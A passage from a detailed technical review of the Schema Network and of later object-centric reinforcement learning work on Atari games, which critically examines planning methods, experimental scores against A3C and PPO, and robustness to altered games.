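Drescher's program had a similar problem. According to Ramstad, it couldn't combine two schemas that each predicted one signal to satisfy a context that needed both, so it had to learn a single schema that predicted the pair. The Schema Network instead assumes the combination is possible and checks it later, when it searches for actions.

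#### The backward pass

The planner picks the reward that could arrive soonest, fixes its value at 1, and searches backwards for actions that would cause it. Suppose the paddle is one column wide and is now in column 3. The ball is falling to the right and will reach the paddle's height in column 5 at step 3. If it bounces, it will be directly under a brick in column 9 at step 7 and earn a point at step 8. The search works back through these conditions:

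- A reward at step 8 requires the ball to be under the brick at step 7.
- For the ball to get there, it has to bounce off the paddle in column 5 at step 3. The ball will be in that column whatever the agent does, so the planner only has to get the paddle there.
- The paddle can be in column 5 at step 3 if it was there at step 2 and stayed, if it moved right from column 4, or if it moved left from column 6.
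- If it was already in column 5 at step 2, it could have moved there from column 4, having moved to column 4 from column 3. It is in column 3 now.

The plan is therefore right, right, stay. If the planner had first tried moving left from column 6, it would have found that the paddle can't reach column 6 by step 2, then gone back and tried another option. This is depth-first search, which follows one option until it succeeds or fails. The search also catches the forward pass's mistakes, because a valid plan can have only one action at each step. If no plan leads to the chosen reward, the planner tries the next reward on the list.

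Once the planner has a plan for a positive reward, it keeps that reward fixed and tries to avoid as many predicted losses as it can. If no positive reward is reachable, the planner starts from the earliest predicted loss. The agent carries out the actions and then plans again.

This method finds a reward, but not necessarily the best one. A planner that always picks the soonest reward would take one point in ten steps over seven points in twelve, even if taking the one point put the seven out of reach. Rewards beyond the planning window don't affect the plan. Gorodetskiy and colleagues' agent sometimes failed to finish Breakout for this reason. After it cleared a path to the top wall, it could no longer find a reward within its window, so it had no goal to plan toward.

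#### Why separate causes help

The backward search works because the network lists each way the paddle could end up in column 5 and what each would require. The planner can choose one of these causes and ignore the others. A neural network that predicts the next frame may be just as accurate, but it calculates its prediction from all its inputs together and doesn't list alternative causes. Planners that use one therefore usually propose actions and simulate their results. With three possible actions, there are 6,561 sequences of eight moves and about 7 × 10²³ sequences of fifty, although good planners try only the promising ones.

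Kansky and colleagues make this their main argument against Interaction Networks and the Neural Physics Engine, two neural models from 2016 that predict how objects affect one another. Keeping causes separate also helps with learning. After one schema accounts for some of the rewards, the learner sets those records aside and looks for the cause of the rest, so it can add a schema for a new cause without changing the existing ones.

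Backward planning isn't always necessary. In Space Invaders, even random actions soon lead to rewards, so Vicarious used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures and explores the promising ones most. Vicarious kept the backward planner for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes blocks onto targets and the first reward may be many moves away. Searching backwards can also be slow, because depth-first search may have to try a huge number of combinations before it finds a plan. Gorodetskiy and colleagues avoid this with a non-exhaustive search, which could miss a plan that exists.

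### What the design takes for granted

#### Someone else identifies the objects

Kansky and colleagues assume that a vision system finds and tracks the entities before the Schema Network receives them. In Breakout, this system also labels each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to and the part of that object. The Schema Network therefore doesn't solve the problem of a red paddle, because its rules for paddles apply only if the vision system labels the red pixels as parts of a paddle. Vicarious argues that extracting objects from Atari games isn't a hard vision problem, and Diuk and colleagues did it for the first screen of Pitfall by grouping pixels of similar colour. But a method that relies on colour could fail if the colours change.

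The choice of labels limits what can transfer. The labels cover 30 parts of a paddle, so a 40-pixel paddle with one label per pixel would have ten parts that appear in no schema. The attributes must also contain all the relevant information. Kansky and colleagues suggest that entities could have hidden properties such as "bounciness", but their system uses only observable properties.

#### Everything is discrete

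Positions, actions and rewards are binary variables. This suits games in which objects move by whole pixels, but approximating a smoothly varying quantity takes many variables. The network also grows quickly. With 1,000 entities, 53 attributes and a window of 50 steps, it has 2.65 million attribute variables, not counting the schemas that connect them. Gorodetskiy and colleagues warn that planning over a long period in a large network could be very difficult in real applications.

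#### The same situation always has the same result

Although Kansky and colleagues define their formulas for probabilities, their algorithm can learn only rules that always hold. Suppose hitting a brick earned a point nine times out of ten. The records would contain identical situations with different results, and any schema that predicted the point would be wrong one time in ten. Kansky and colleagues therefore remove contradictory records before learning starts. Drescher's program could handle such a brick because it kept unreliable schemas and recorded how often each one was right.

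Vicarious acknowledges that random actions are a problem for its learner and used games without them. It argues that researchers added randomness to Atari games to defeat agents that memorise sequences of moves, which a Schema Network doesn't do. That is a reasonable response to concerns about memorisation, but it doesn't show whether the learner could cope when the console repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, as in Farebrother and colleagues' tests.

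#### Causes are close to their effects

A schema can use only what lies within a fixed distance of the entity it makes a prediction about. This keeps the number of features manageable and rules out some shortcuts, such as a schema for the ball that depends on a scoreboard in a far corner. But some real causes are also far away. In Space Invaders, the whole formation of aliens turns round when one of them reaches the edge of the screen, so an alien on the other side has nothing nearby to explain its turn. In Pong, the opponent's paddle responds to a ball that may be most of the screen away, so a schema with a small neighbourhood couldn't predict the paddle's movement. Increasing the distance would help, but it would also add features and more chance patterns that could be mistaken for rules.

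#### The rules stay the same

If the ball starts drifting to the right, the agent will plan with outdated rules for the ball's movement until it learns new ones. The agent could keep its rules for the paddle and for rewards, which is an advantage over retraining a whole policy. But the old records of the ball's movement contradict the new ones, and the learning algorithm doesn't allow contradictions. To learn the new physics, the agent would have to recognise that the game had changed and discard the outdated records, or receive an extra attribute that distinguishes the two versions.

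## What did the Schema Network experiments show, and what did they leave untested?

Kansky and colleagues compared the Schema Network with A3C, and with an extension of A3C called Progressive Networks, on their own version of Breakout. The Schema Network did better in every comparison. The reason is less clear, because A3C had very little training and the two agents differed in several ways.

### The Breakout scores

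In this version of Breakout, the player loses points when a ball gets past the paddle, so scores can be negative. A3C trained on 200,000 frames of the standard game. The Schema Network trained on 100,000 frames of a smaller version called Mini Breakout, so even the standard game was new to it. Both then played four altered versions without further training, for at most 2,500 frames an episode. One had a raised paddle, one had a wall in the middle, and one had a block of bricks that jumped to a random place when hit. The fourth, called Juggling, had no bricks and three balls, launched so that a perfect player would never drop one.

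The team tested two versions of A3C. One received only the image, and the other also received 34 image layers. Four of these layers marked the kind of object each pixel belonged to, and 30 marked the parts of the paddle. The table gives average scores and standard deviations.

| Version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
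| Offset Paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle Wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random Target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

The wall lowered the Schema Network's score by about one point. Raising the paddle improved its score, perhaps because the ball returns to a higher paddle sooner, leaving time for more hits. The team also averaged the frames of a game with the wall into a single picture, which showed that the Schema Network kept the ball away from the wall most of the time. The picture is better evidence of deliberate aiming than the score alone.

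Juggling is the Schema Network's most impressive result, with an average score of −0.11. The highest possible score is zero, according to Vicarious' *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*, the notes to the released games. To play well, the agent has to go to whichever falling ball will arrive first, a choice that never comes up with only one ball. The planner makes that choice without practice because, when it can't find a reward, it works backwards from the earliest loss it predicts.

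Some of the learned rules are likely to be wrong in Random Target, but this probably does little harm. The network can still predict that hitting a brick earns a point, and it makes a new plan once the block has moved.

### How far did A3C fall?

Kansky and colleagues left out A3C's score on the standard game because A3C had trained on that game, so the score wouldn't be zero-shot. Without it, readers can't tell how much skill A3C lost when the wall was added, since its score of 9.55 with the wall would be a small drop from 10 but a large one from 35. Vicarious says the agent reached expert scores on the original game but gives no number.

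It may not have played well, since 200,000 frames is less than an hour of play at 60 frames a second. Gamrian and Goldberg trained A3C on 43 million frames of Atari Breakout, over 200 times as many, to reach about 300 points. The frame counts aren't directly comparable, because the two games differ and the Vicarious version may be quicker to learn.

The choice of runs favoured A3C, whose scores are averaged over the best two of five training runs, while the Schema Network's are averaged over all five. Unlucky A3C runs therefore can't explain the gap in scores, although picking the best two doesn't help much if all five were too short.

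A3C's scores also varied widely. On Offset Paddle it averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 20. An agent that missed every ball would score well below zero, so A3C must have hit a fair number of bricks and lost about as many points through missed balls. Kansky and colleagues note that the Schema Network beat the better A3C by more than one standard deviation on every version. In Juggling the lead barely exceeded that threshold, at 17.41 against A3C's standard deviation of 17.39.

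The Schema Network scored nearly the same on the standard game and with the wall, which is good evidence, even without the comparison to A3C, that what it learned carried over. The evidence that A3C's skill did not carry over is much weaker. Better evidence on that point comes from later studies, which trained model-free agents for tens or hundreds of millions of frames and measured them before and after the change.

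### Bricks that cost a point

Another test examined whether the agents had learned during training that six colours of brick earn a point and two lose one. It used the screen with good bricks on one half and bad bricks on the other. An agent that hits both halves equally often earns nothing from bricks on average, while one that has learned the difference should aim for the good half.

Kansky and colleagues reported rather different scores for this test in an earlier draft of the paper.

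| Agent | Published paper | Earlier draft |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, image only | −3.80 ± 7.55 | 5.95 ± 5.53 |
| A3C, image and objects | 1.55 ± 6.41 | −1.75 ± 6.93 |
| Schema Network | 5.77 ± 4.30 | 6.34 ± 4.53 |

In the published version, the Schema Network leads the better A3C by 4.22 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either. That doesn't make the lead meaningless, because an average over many games is much steadier than a single game. If each average covers n independent games, the standard error of the difference is

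√[(4.30² + 6.41²) ÷ n]

This is 1.41 if each played 30 games, and a lead three times that size would be convincing. With five games each, it is 3.45, and the lead could easily be chance. The paper doesn't give the number of games.

More worryingly, A3C with only the image came within 0.39 points of the Schema Network in the draft, and adding object information lowered its score. The Schema Network had half as much training in the draft as in the published paper, but A3C had 200,000 frames in both. Both texts describe A3C as scoring near zero and preferring neither half, which doesn't fit a score of 5.95. Because the results are so unstable, we can't learn much about A3C from the test.

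Even a stable score would have been hard to interpret, because it depends on both which bricks the agent hits and how many balls it misses. An agent could aim only at good bricks and still score near zero by missing the ball. Separate counts of good and bad bricks hit would have shown more directly whether the agent was aiming for the good ones.

### Progressive Networks

A Progressive Network learns a series of games by adding a new network for each one. It freezes the networks that learned the earlier games and feeds their internal features to the new one through extra connections. Freezing keeps it from forgetting old games, but it grows quickly. Ten games need 45 sets of connections between pairs of networks, and twenty need 190.

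Kansky and colleagues trained a Progressive Network and a Schema Network on 100,000 frames of ordinary Breakout, then gave both another 45,000 frames with the wall in the middle. The Progressive Network took considerable time to learn the new version. The Schema Network played it well from the start and learned nothing from the extra frames, since it already had all the rules it needed.

This is a real advantage, but the comparison is a little unfair to Progressive Networks, which were designed to learn a new game faster, not to play it without training on it. The first network had only 100,000 frames to learn anything worth transferring, half as many as A3C had in the other tests. Kansky and colleagues also didn't compare the Progressive Network with an A3C trained only on the wall version, so we can't tell whether the earlier training helped.

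### Space Invaders and Sokoban

Vicarious reported tests on two more games in August 2017. The first was its own version of Space Invaders, and this time Vicarious gave A3C's score on the original game. The table shows averages with standard deviations.

| Version | A3C | Schema Network | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.2 ± 11.60 | 46.5 ± 5.98 | −8.65 ± 12.21 |
| One alien | 6.94 ± 6.52 | 9.7 ± 4.21 | 7.45 ± 6.49 |
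| Two aliens | 6.06 ± 9.68 | 10.7 ± 3.35 | 0.58 ± 13.17 |
| Bunkers 3% higher | 34.5 ± 17.64 | 45.4 ± 8.78 | −9.19 ± 12.77 |

This experiment is much better than the Breakout one. Both agents score close to the maximum of 50 points in the original game, so they start with similar scores. Raising the bunkers, the shields that the player hides behind, lowered A3C's score by 9.7 points and the Schema Network's by 1.1. A3C lost 17% of its lead over random play, and the Schema Network lost 1%.

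A3C was more fragile, but it kept most of its skill. If every average covers 30 games, as the Schema Network's score on the original game does, A3C's drop is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real, but it is far smaller than the collapse the Breakout scores suggest.

The version with one alien doesn't distinguish the agents well. Random play scored 7.45 there, slightly more than A3C and only about two points less than the Schema Network. With two aliens, A3C beat random play by about half as much as the Schema Network did.

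The second game was Sokoban, a block-pushing puzzle. The Schema Network learned the rules in small, simple rooms, then solved a larger puzzle and another that Vicarious designed to be hard even for people. This kind of transfer suits the design, because pushing a block depends only on the neighbouring squares and works the same way in every layout. But Vicarious didn't test another agent, and it showed individual solutions rather than a success rate over a set of puzzles, so we don't know how often the network fails.

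### The missing test of new rules

The ball and paddle move the same way in every Breakout version in the published paper. A correct schema for bouncing applies automatically to a new wall, so these experiments test whether the learner finds correct rules, but not what happens when the rules change.

The team did build a game for that purpose. In the draft, Kansky and colleagues mention a version with moving obstacles that "required additional training to adapt to the new dynamics". They gave no score and didn't say how much training it took. The published paper omits that sentence and 25 labels for parts of obstacles, which reduced the number of attributes from 78 to 53. The game is still among those Vicarious released.

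Needing more training here isn't a serious failure, because neither an agent nor a person can know how an obstacle will move without having seen one move. How much training the Schema Network needed compared with A3C matters more, but the team published no figures on that.

The Space Invaders experiments have the same gap. Vicarious wrote its own version of the game partly so that it could change things like bullet speed, but the only scores it published for altered games are for fewer aliens and higher bunkers.

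The Schema Network also received correct labels every time, so none of the tests checked what happens when the vision system makes a mistake.

### Which part of the design helped?

The Schema Network differs from A3C in at least three ways. It receives objects instead of pixels, it learns a model of the game instead of a policy, and it plans while it plays. Any one of these differences, or all three together, might account for the better transfer. The only attempt to separate them was a test of A3C with object information.

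The group has interpreted that version in two ways. In the paper, Kansky and colleagues credit part of the Schema Network's success to its use of objects, and suggest that object information can also help agents like A3C learn and generalise. In the August post, Vicarious instead calls the improvement in A3C's generalisation minor, which supports its argument that the real advantage comes from learned causes and planning.

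The Breakout scores fall somewhere between these accounts. Object information closed 56% of the gap between A3C and the Schema Network on Juggling and 26% on Offset Paddle. It made almost no difference on Random Target and slightly lowered the score on Middle Wall. Even with object information, A3C remained far behind the Schema Network on all four versions.

This doesn't rule out objects as the main cause, because the two agents received the information in different forms. A3C got image layers in which every label has a fixed place on the screen. It had to learn from an hour's worth of play that a ball just above the paddle means the same thing wherever the paddle is. The Schema Network didn't have to learn this because it got a description of what surrounds each object. Kansky and colleagues didn't test a model-free agent given the same descriptions, which would have been a fairer control.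 They also didn't test an agent that kept the objects and the planner but replaced the schemas with a neural network that predicts the next frame, which would have been another useful control.

In the Space Invaders test, the agent planned only forwards, yet its skill carried over to higher bunkers. Good transfer evidently doesn't always need backward planning.

Kansky and colleagues could also have given more direct evidence that the network had learned the right causes. They emphasise that people can read schemas, but they don't list the ones the network learned for Breakout or report how often its predictions were right. They say only that the predictions became accurate enough for successful planning. A list would have shown, for example, whether the rule for earning a point depends on the brick's colour and not on where the ball hit it.

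In *QORA*, Stella and Loguinov (2024) criticise the Schema Network for representing objects in a way that is specific to each game. The criticism fits the Breakout tests, where more than half of the labels were for parts of the paddle. Stella and Loguinov's own system also learns rules about objects, but it starts from general properties, such as position and colour, and learns which relations between objects matter. It solves only part of the problem, because someone must still supply the objects and sort them into classes.

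### Attempts to repeat and extend the work

Nobody appears to have published an independent reproduction of the 2017 results. Vicarious released the Breakout games in a repository that it archived in December 2024, but the repository's notes describe only the games, not the agent. Anyone repeating the experiments would probably have to rebuild the Schema Network from the paper, and the paper's formulas do not distinguish a rising ball from a falling one.

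For the Delta Schema Network of 2020, Gorodetskiy and colleagues wrote their own version of the schema network's learner and planner and tested it on Breakout, with 36 points available and three lives. When they added a second ball, the agent's average score stayed about the same without further training. This supports the claim that schemas carry over to new arrangements. But a second ball adds chances to score as well as chances to lose a life, so a similar score doesn't prove that the agent played equally well.

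The Schema Network experiments also compared the agent with DQN, which took far longer to reach the same score. But the comparison included only one DQN run, and the Schema Network agent received a correct label for every pixel.

In some games, Gorodetskiy and colleagues' agent, which plans only to reach rewards, failed to clear all the bricks because the next reward lay beyond its planning window. The original Schema Network also plans to avoid losses, so it might cope better by keeping the ball in play until a brick came within range. The 2017 scores don't show whether it does, because Kansky and colleagues stopped each game after 2,500 frames and didn't report how often their agent cleared the wall.

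Gorodetskiy and colleagues changed what the schemas predict, let them use two frames instead of one, and replaced the search for a plan, so their work isn't a reproduction. They also didn't test the altered games from 2017 or run A3C.

Some of the original team have since moved to Google DeepMind and taken the ideas in other directions. Two of them, Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and Dileep George, worked with Guntupalli, Vasudeva Raju and colleagues (2023), in *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning*. Despite the name, these schemas aren't rules about objects, and the paper doesn't cite the Schema Network. A graph schema is a map. Its nodes are places, and its edges give the probability, T, of moving from one place to another with each action. A separate table, E, records what the agent sees at each place. When the agent enters a new room with a familiar layout,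 it keeps T and learns only a new E, choosing the one that makes its observations, x, most probable given its actions, a:

maximise p(x | a; T, E) over E

In one test, the agent moved around a 4-by-4 grid of symbols that changed places every episode. It learned the layout in 900 steps, while an earlier neural network needed more than a billion training steps to reach its best performance. In simulated 3D rooms with new colours and lighting, it picked out the right layout from six within 2,000 steps, compared with about 50,000 to learn a room from scratch.

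This approach handles a familiar layout that looks different, the problem that the Schema Network left to its vision system. But the agent has to explore the new room before it can plan a route, and Guntupalli and colleagues tested the approach only on navigation, not on games with moving objects.

Lázaro-Gredilla and Xinghua Lou, two of the 2017 authors, later returned to learning the rules of games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025). In that work, a language model writes a game's rules as a Python program, using a description of the game and records of random play. A standard planner then uses the program to choose moves. Like the Schema Network, this agent separates learning the rules from planning with them, but its programs can also handle chance and hidden cards. In nine of ten board and card games, it matched or beat the language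 model Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) independently reproduces part of this work, the advantage over a language model on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. The 2017 results have no outside reproduction. The 2026 paper also shows that a program that predicts random play accurately may still not be good enough to win with, so even a published accuracy figure for the Schema Network's predictions wouldn't have guaranteed that it could play well.

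## Do agents that see objects instead of pixels cope better?

The Schema Network's scores don't show how much of its success came from seeing objects. Later studies tested this by training ordinary model-free agents on objects instead of pixels. These agents cope well with new colours when the object detector works, but many changes to gameplay still make them fail. Their robustness also depends heavily on how their input describes the objects.

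### Finding the objects

Most of this research gets its objects from *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), a tool for Atari games. It can either read the objects' positions from the console's memory, the same memory that *HackAtari* overwrites to alter games, or search the image for patches of known colours. Reading the memory is fast and almost always right, so researchers usually choose it.

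OCAtari can read object positions from the game's memory instead of the screen. Painting Breakout's paddle red doesn't change the memory cell that holds its position, so OCAtari still reports a paddle in the same place. An agent that copes with the red paddle may do so only because OCAtari located the paddle for it.

Outside a few well-studied games, agents usually can't read information about objects from the game's memory. Unsupervised object discovery instead trains a network to separate objects in unlabelled images. One well-known method, Slot Attention, gives the network a small set of vectors called slots. The slots compete for each part of the image over several rounds, and the network then has to reconstruct the whole image from them. This encourages each slot to describe one object but does not guarantee it.

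A method called SPACE also learns by redrawing the image, but it encodes the background separately from the objects. For each possible object, it records whether one is present, where it is and what it looks like. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, added training to SPACE that uses motion to improve the locations and encourages the network to describe an object the same way in successive frames. They then grouped similar descriptions into classes, such as "ball", and tracked each object between frames to calculate its speed.

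Brown and Berseth (2026) point out in *SegDAC* that most object-based agents rely on a fixed number of slots, on redrawing the image, or on extra training goals. Their own agent learns from a varying number of objects segmented from the image.

### Masks, lists and named relations

The simplest way to use detected objects is to black out everything else. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, call this OCCAM. The detector draws a box around each object, OCCAM masks the rest of the frame, and an ordinary image network learns from the result. They tried four versions:

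- **Object masks** keep each object's appearance.
- **Binary masks** fill every box with white, so the agent sees where objects are but not what they look like.
- **Class masks** fill each box with a shade that stands for the type of object.
- **Planes** put each type of object in a separate black-and-white image.

Planes resemble the image layers that Kansky and colleagues gave to A3C, except that A3C also received the ordinary picture.

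A second approach replaces the image with a list of numbers, such as the horizontal and vertical positions of the ball and both paddles in the last two frames. This input is far smaller than an image, but it doesn't directly show which objects are close together. A ball just above a paddle produces much the same local pattern anywhere in an image, but the numbers in the list change with its position, so the network has to learn what those cases have in common.

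Delfosse and colleagues exposed the Pong shortcut with readable agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). These agents work from named relations between the listed objects, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to play from these relations, and an algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that people can read. In Skiing, for example, one tree steers right when the player is more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left-hand flag.

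Decision trees depend more than neural networks on being given the relations between objects. Each test in a tree compares one number with a threshold. A single test on the vertical distance from the paddle to the ball is enough to decide whether to move up, but a tree given only the two heights needs a long series of tests to cover the possible combinations. Removing the relations lowered the trees' scores on six of nine games. It significantly affected the neural versions on only one, Seaquest, because a network can learn to calculate the distance by subtracting one position from the other.

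SCoBots matched or beat pixel agents on all nine original games, with some human help. The researchers deleted relations they considered irrelevant and used others to add rewards. In Kangaroo, SCoBots scored well by punching monkeys until the researchers rewarded them for getting closer to the baby, after which they completed the level. A readable list of objects makes such corrections easy, but a person has to know what to correct.

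SCoBots uses relations chosen by hand. DORA, a model of human analogy that the psychologist Leonidas Doumas and colleagues extended to video games in 2022, learns relations such as "right of" and "above" by comparing objects. In Breakout it learns, roughly, to move the paddle right when the ball is to its right. In Pong the paddle moves vertically, so that rule doesn't apply directly. DORA matches the roles in the two games, replacing "right of" with "above" and "right" with "up", and can then play Pong without practising it. Switching from Breakout to Pong is a much larger change than raising a paddle, but it suits the method unusually well because keeping the paddle in line with the ball is most of what either game requires. DORA also still needs a preprocessing step to supply the objects.

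### New colours and new rules

Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on the original versions of 12 Atari games for 40 million frames, with three training runs for each kind of input. They then tested the agents on altered versions without further training. The table shows scores before and after some of the changes. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a winding river.

| Game and change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes | Object list |
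|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, both boxers recoloured | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| River Raid, new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → 12 | 21 → −21 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |
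| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 | 7,188 → 264 | 1,697 → 73 |

Much of the apparent success of object-based inputs in the first three rows follows from their design. Binary masks and planes contain no colour, so recolouring the paddle leaves the agent's input unchanged as long as OCAtari still finds the paddle. The agent with object masks faced a harder test because it could still see what the objects looked like, and it lost nearly half its Breakout score.

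Even when an agent's input leaves out colour, a new appearance can lower its score if it changes an object's label. When the enemies in Amidar became pigs, the agent with planes fell from 526 points to 108, while the one with binary masks went from 520 to 531. Perhaps the pigs appeared in a plane that the first agent had rarely seen used for enemies.

The Pong result is more informative. With a lazy opponent, the agent that learned from a list lost every point, while all the masked agents still won on average. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the masked agents did better because image networks process small patches first. The ball touches the agent's paddle but the opponent's paddle never does, so an image network shown only objects may find it easier to learn from the ball. If so, an agent can avoid the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle without named relations or a person to delete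 the misleading ones.

However, the scores don't show which mask is best. Against the lazy opponent, the confidence interval for the binary-mask agent's score ran from −2 to 20. When the console repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, the score of the agent with object masks fell to 12, while that of the agent with planes rose to 17.

Masking clearly hurt the agents when the river changed shape. The detector didn't count the riverbanks as objects, so the masks removed them. This didn't show in scores on the original game, where the masked agents matched the pixel agent, apparently because they had learned the river's course from experience. When the river became straight, they lost almost two-thirds of their points, while the pixel agent, which could see the banks, lost 15%.

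The agents were unreliable in Freeway with stopped cars and in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, whatever kind of input they received. Knowing where the cars are doesn't help an agent whose policy depends on how those cars usually move.

The 2025 study that compared agents with people on simplified games found a similar pattern in its object-centric agents. Colour changes did little harm, and SCoBots' performance fell by about 20% overall, but most gameplay changes still made these agents fail. The study comes from largely the same group that developed OCAtari, SCoBots and OCCAM, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation either.

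*Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), by the six researchers behind OCCAM, concludes that planes make agents substantially more robust to altered games while keeping their scores on the originals competitive. Agents that received both planes and ordinary pixels were also more robust than agents given only pixels, and learned from less experience. Adding the pixels could let an agent see features that the detector leaves out, such as the riverbanks, but it also restores the colours and backgrounds that can mislead it. In an earlier study, *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Lake (2020) substantially raised the Frostbite score of Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, by giving it simple hand-designed object representations.

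### Positions measured from the player

The list of objects did badly in these tests, but the way it described positions may be partly to blame. Like most object-centric agents, it used absolute coordinates, measured from a corner of the screen. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, measure every position from an important object instead, which they call the anchor. In most Atari games, the anchor is the player. For each object i, the agent receives

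relative position = R(pᵢ − pₐ)

relative velocity = R(vᵢ − vₐ)

In these formulas, p is a position, v is a velocity, and a stands for the anchor. R rotates the result so that directions are measured relative to the way the anchor faces. The player in an Atari game has no meaningful heading, so R has no effect there and the formulas reduce to subtraction.

In Asterix, the player moves between platforms and collects objects such as cauldrons. Suppose the player is at (40, 100) and a cauldron is at (45, 100), five pixels to the right. If someone shifts the whole scene 8 pixels right and 6 pixels down, the player is at (48, 106) and the cauldron at (53, 106). All four absolute coordinates have changed, but the cauldron's relative position is still (5, 0):

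| | Player | Cauldron | Cauldron relative to player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene | (40, 100) | (45, 100) | (5, 0) |
| Shifted scene | (48, 106) | (53, 106) | (5, 0) |

A policy that uses only relative positions must therefore respond the same way to both scenes. Derstroff and colleagues prove this for any shift or rotation of the whole scene. The proof doesn't cover changes that move only one object. If only the cauldron moves three pixels to the right, its relative position becomes (8, 0), and the agent must have learned what to do there, though it can learn this on any platform and use it on all the others.

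#### The network and its scores

Their agent, ORBiT, feeds the relative positions to a transformer, a network that can compare every object with every other. The transformer accepts any number of objects in any order. The team compared ORBiT with the same transformer using absolute coordinates, with a simpler network that takes the objects as a fixed-length list, and with a PPO agent that took pixels as input. Each agent trained on 13 games for 40 million frames, with five runs per game.

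On the original games, ORBiT had a human-normalised score of 1.10, compared with 0.54 for the transformer with absolute coordinates and 0.69 for the pixel agent. Relative coordinates raised the simpler network's score from 0.62 to 0.77. The transformer gained more, mainly because of a few games, especially Asterix, where its score rose from 10,848 to 213,542.

To measure robustness, the team calculated how much of its performance each agent retained:

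performance retained = (altered score − lowest possible score) ÷ (original score − lowest possible score)

For example, the transformer with absolute coordinates scored 18 in ordinary Pong and −20 with the opponent hidden. The lowest possible score is −21, so it went from 39 points above the minimum to 1, retaining about 3%. The next table shows the average loss when the whole picture moved, and on ten games altered with *HackAtari*.

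| Agent | Loss when the picture moved | Loss on altered games |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 88% | 7% |
| Simple network, absolute coordinates | 44% | 62% |
| Simple network, relative coordinates | 5% | 7% |
| Transformer, absolute coordinates | 50% | 30% |
| ORBiT (transformer, relative coordinates) | 1% | 4% |

The losses of 1% and 5% in the first column are chance variation, since the agent's input is identical before and after the shift. The second column is better evidence because the formula doesn't guarantee its results. When Freeway's cars stopped, the scores of the two agents with absolute coordinates fell from 31 to 8 and 0, while both agents with relative coordinates stayed at 32. When Pong's opponent was hidden, the scores of the agents with absolute coordinates fell from 18 to about −20, while those with relative coordinates kept their scores of 13 and 18 or did slightly better.

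It isn't clear why relative coordinates prevented the Pong failure. They directly give the agent the heights of both the ball and the opponent relative to its own paddle, so copying the opponent should be as easy to learn as following the ball. Derstroff and colleagues didn't investigate this or test the lazy opponent.

Relative coordinates didn't help with every change either. Adding gravity to Breakout lowered ORBiT's score by about 16% and that of the transformer with absolute coordinates by about 15%. In a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, ORBiT's score fell from 2,449 to 214. This drop barely affects the overall figure of 4% because that figure is an interquartile mean, which ignores the worst quarter of the results. An agent could therefore fail completely on two of the ten games and still show almost no loss.

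ORBiT has only a small advantage over the pixel agent on the altered games. The difference is clearest in Frostbite, where ORBiT's score fell from 261 to 215 and the pixel agent's from 285 to 46, but both played badly even before the change. The pixel agent looks much more robust here than in most earlier tests, which shows how much the results depend on the changes a study includes. There is firmer evidence that, for agents that receive lists of objects, relative coordinates are far more robust than absolute ones.

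#### Choosing the anchor

The team used a small game called Tag to test how much the choice of anchor matters. The agent chases a moving target around a square arena with five moving distractors and two fixed landmarks. In 500 steps, ORBiT made 22.4 catches with the player as the anchor, 20.7 with the target, 1.4 with a landmark and 0.7 with a distractor. The transformer with absolute coordinates made 1.8.

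Relative coordinates help because they measure positions from something that matters to the agent's next decision. Protection from shifts of the whole scene can't explain the gain, because measuring from a fixed landmark also protects against those shifts, yet the agent played no better that way than with absolute coordinates.

With the player as the anchor, ORBiT trained with five distractors did equally well with any number from zero to ten, without further training. But its object types are fixed before training, so it cannot represent a new kind of object, such as a wall added to Breakout.

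A person also has to choose the anchor for each game, and the best choice isn't always the player. In simulated table football, where the agent controls eleven figures, the anchor was the ball, and ORBiT beat the transformer with absolute coordinates by 49,927 goals to 73. But in Pong, measuring from the player may have made the game harder to learn. ORBiT scored 13 on the original version, against 18 for the same network with absolute coordinates, perhaps because it no longer received the paddle's position on the screen directly.

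### When the detector makes mistakes

ORBiT's experiments used positions read from the console's memory, and Derstroff and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a perfect detector. The player, which serves as the anchor, must also be visible at all times, because the agent locates every other object relative to it. If the detector places the player three pixels too far left, every other object appears three pixels too far right. The agent can't calculate any relative positions in a frame where the detector loses the player.

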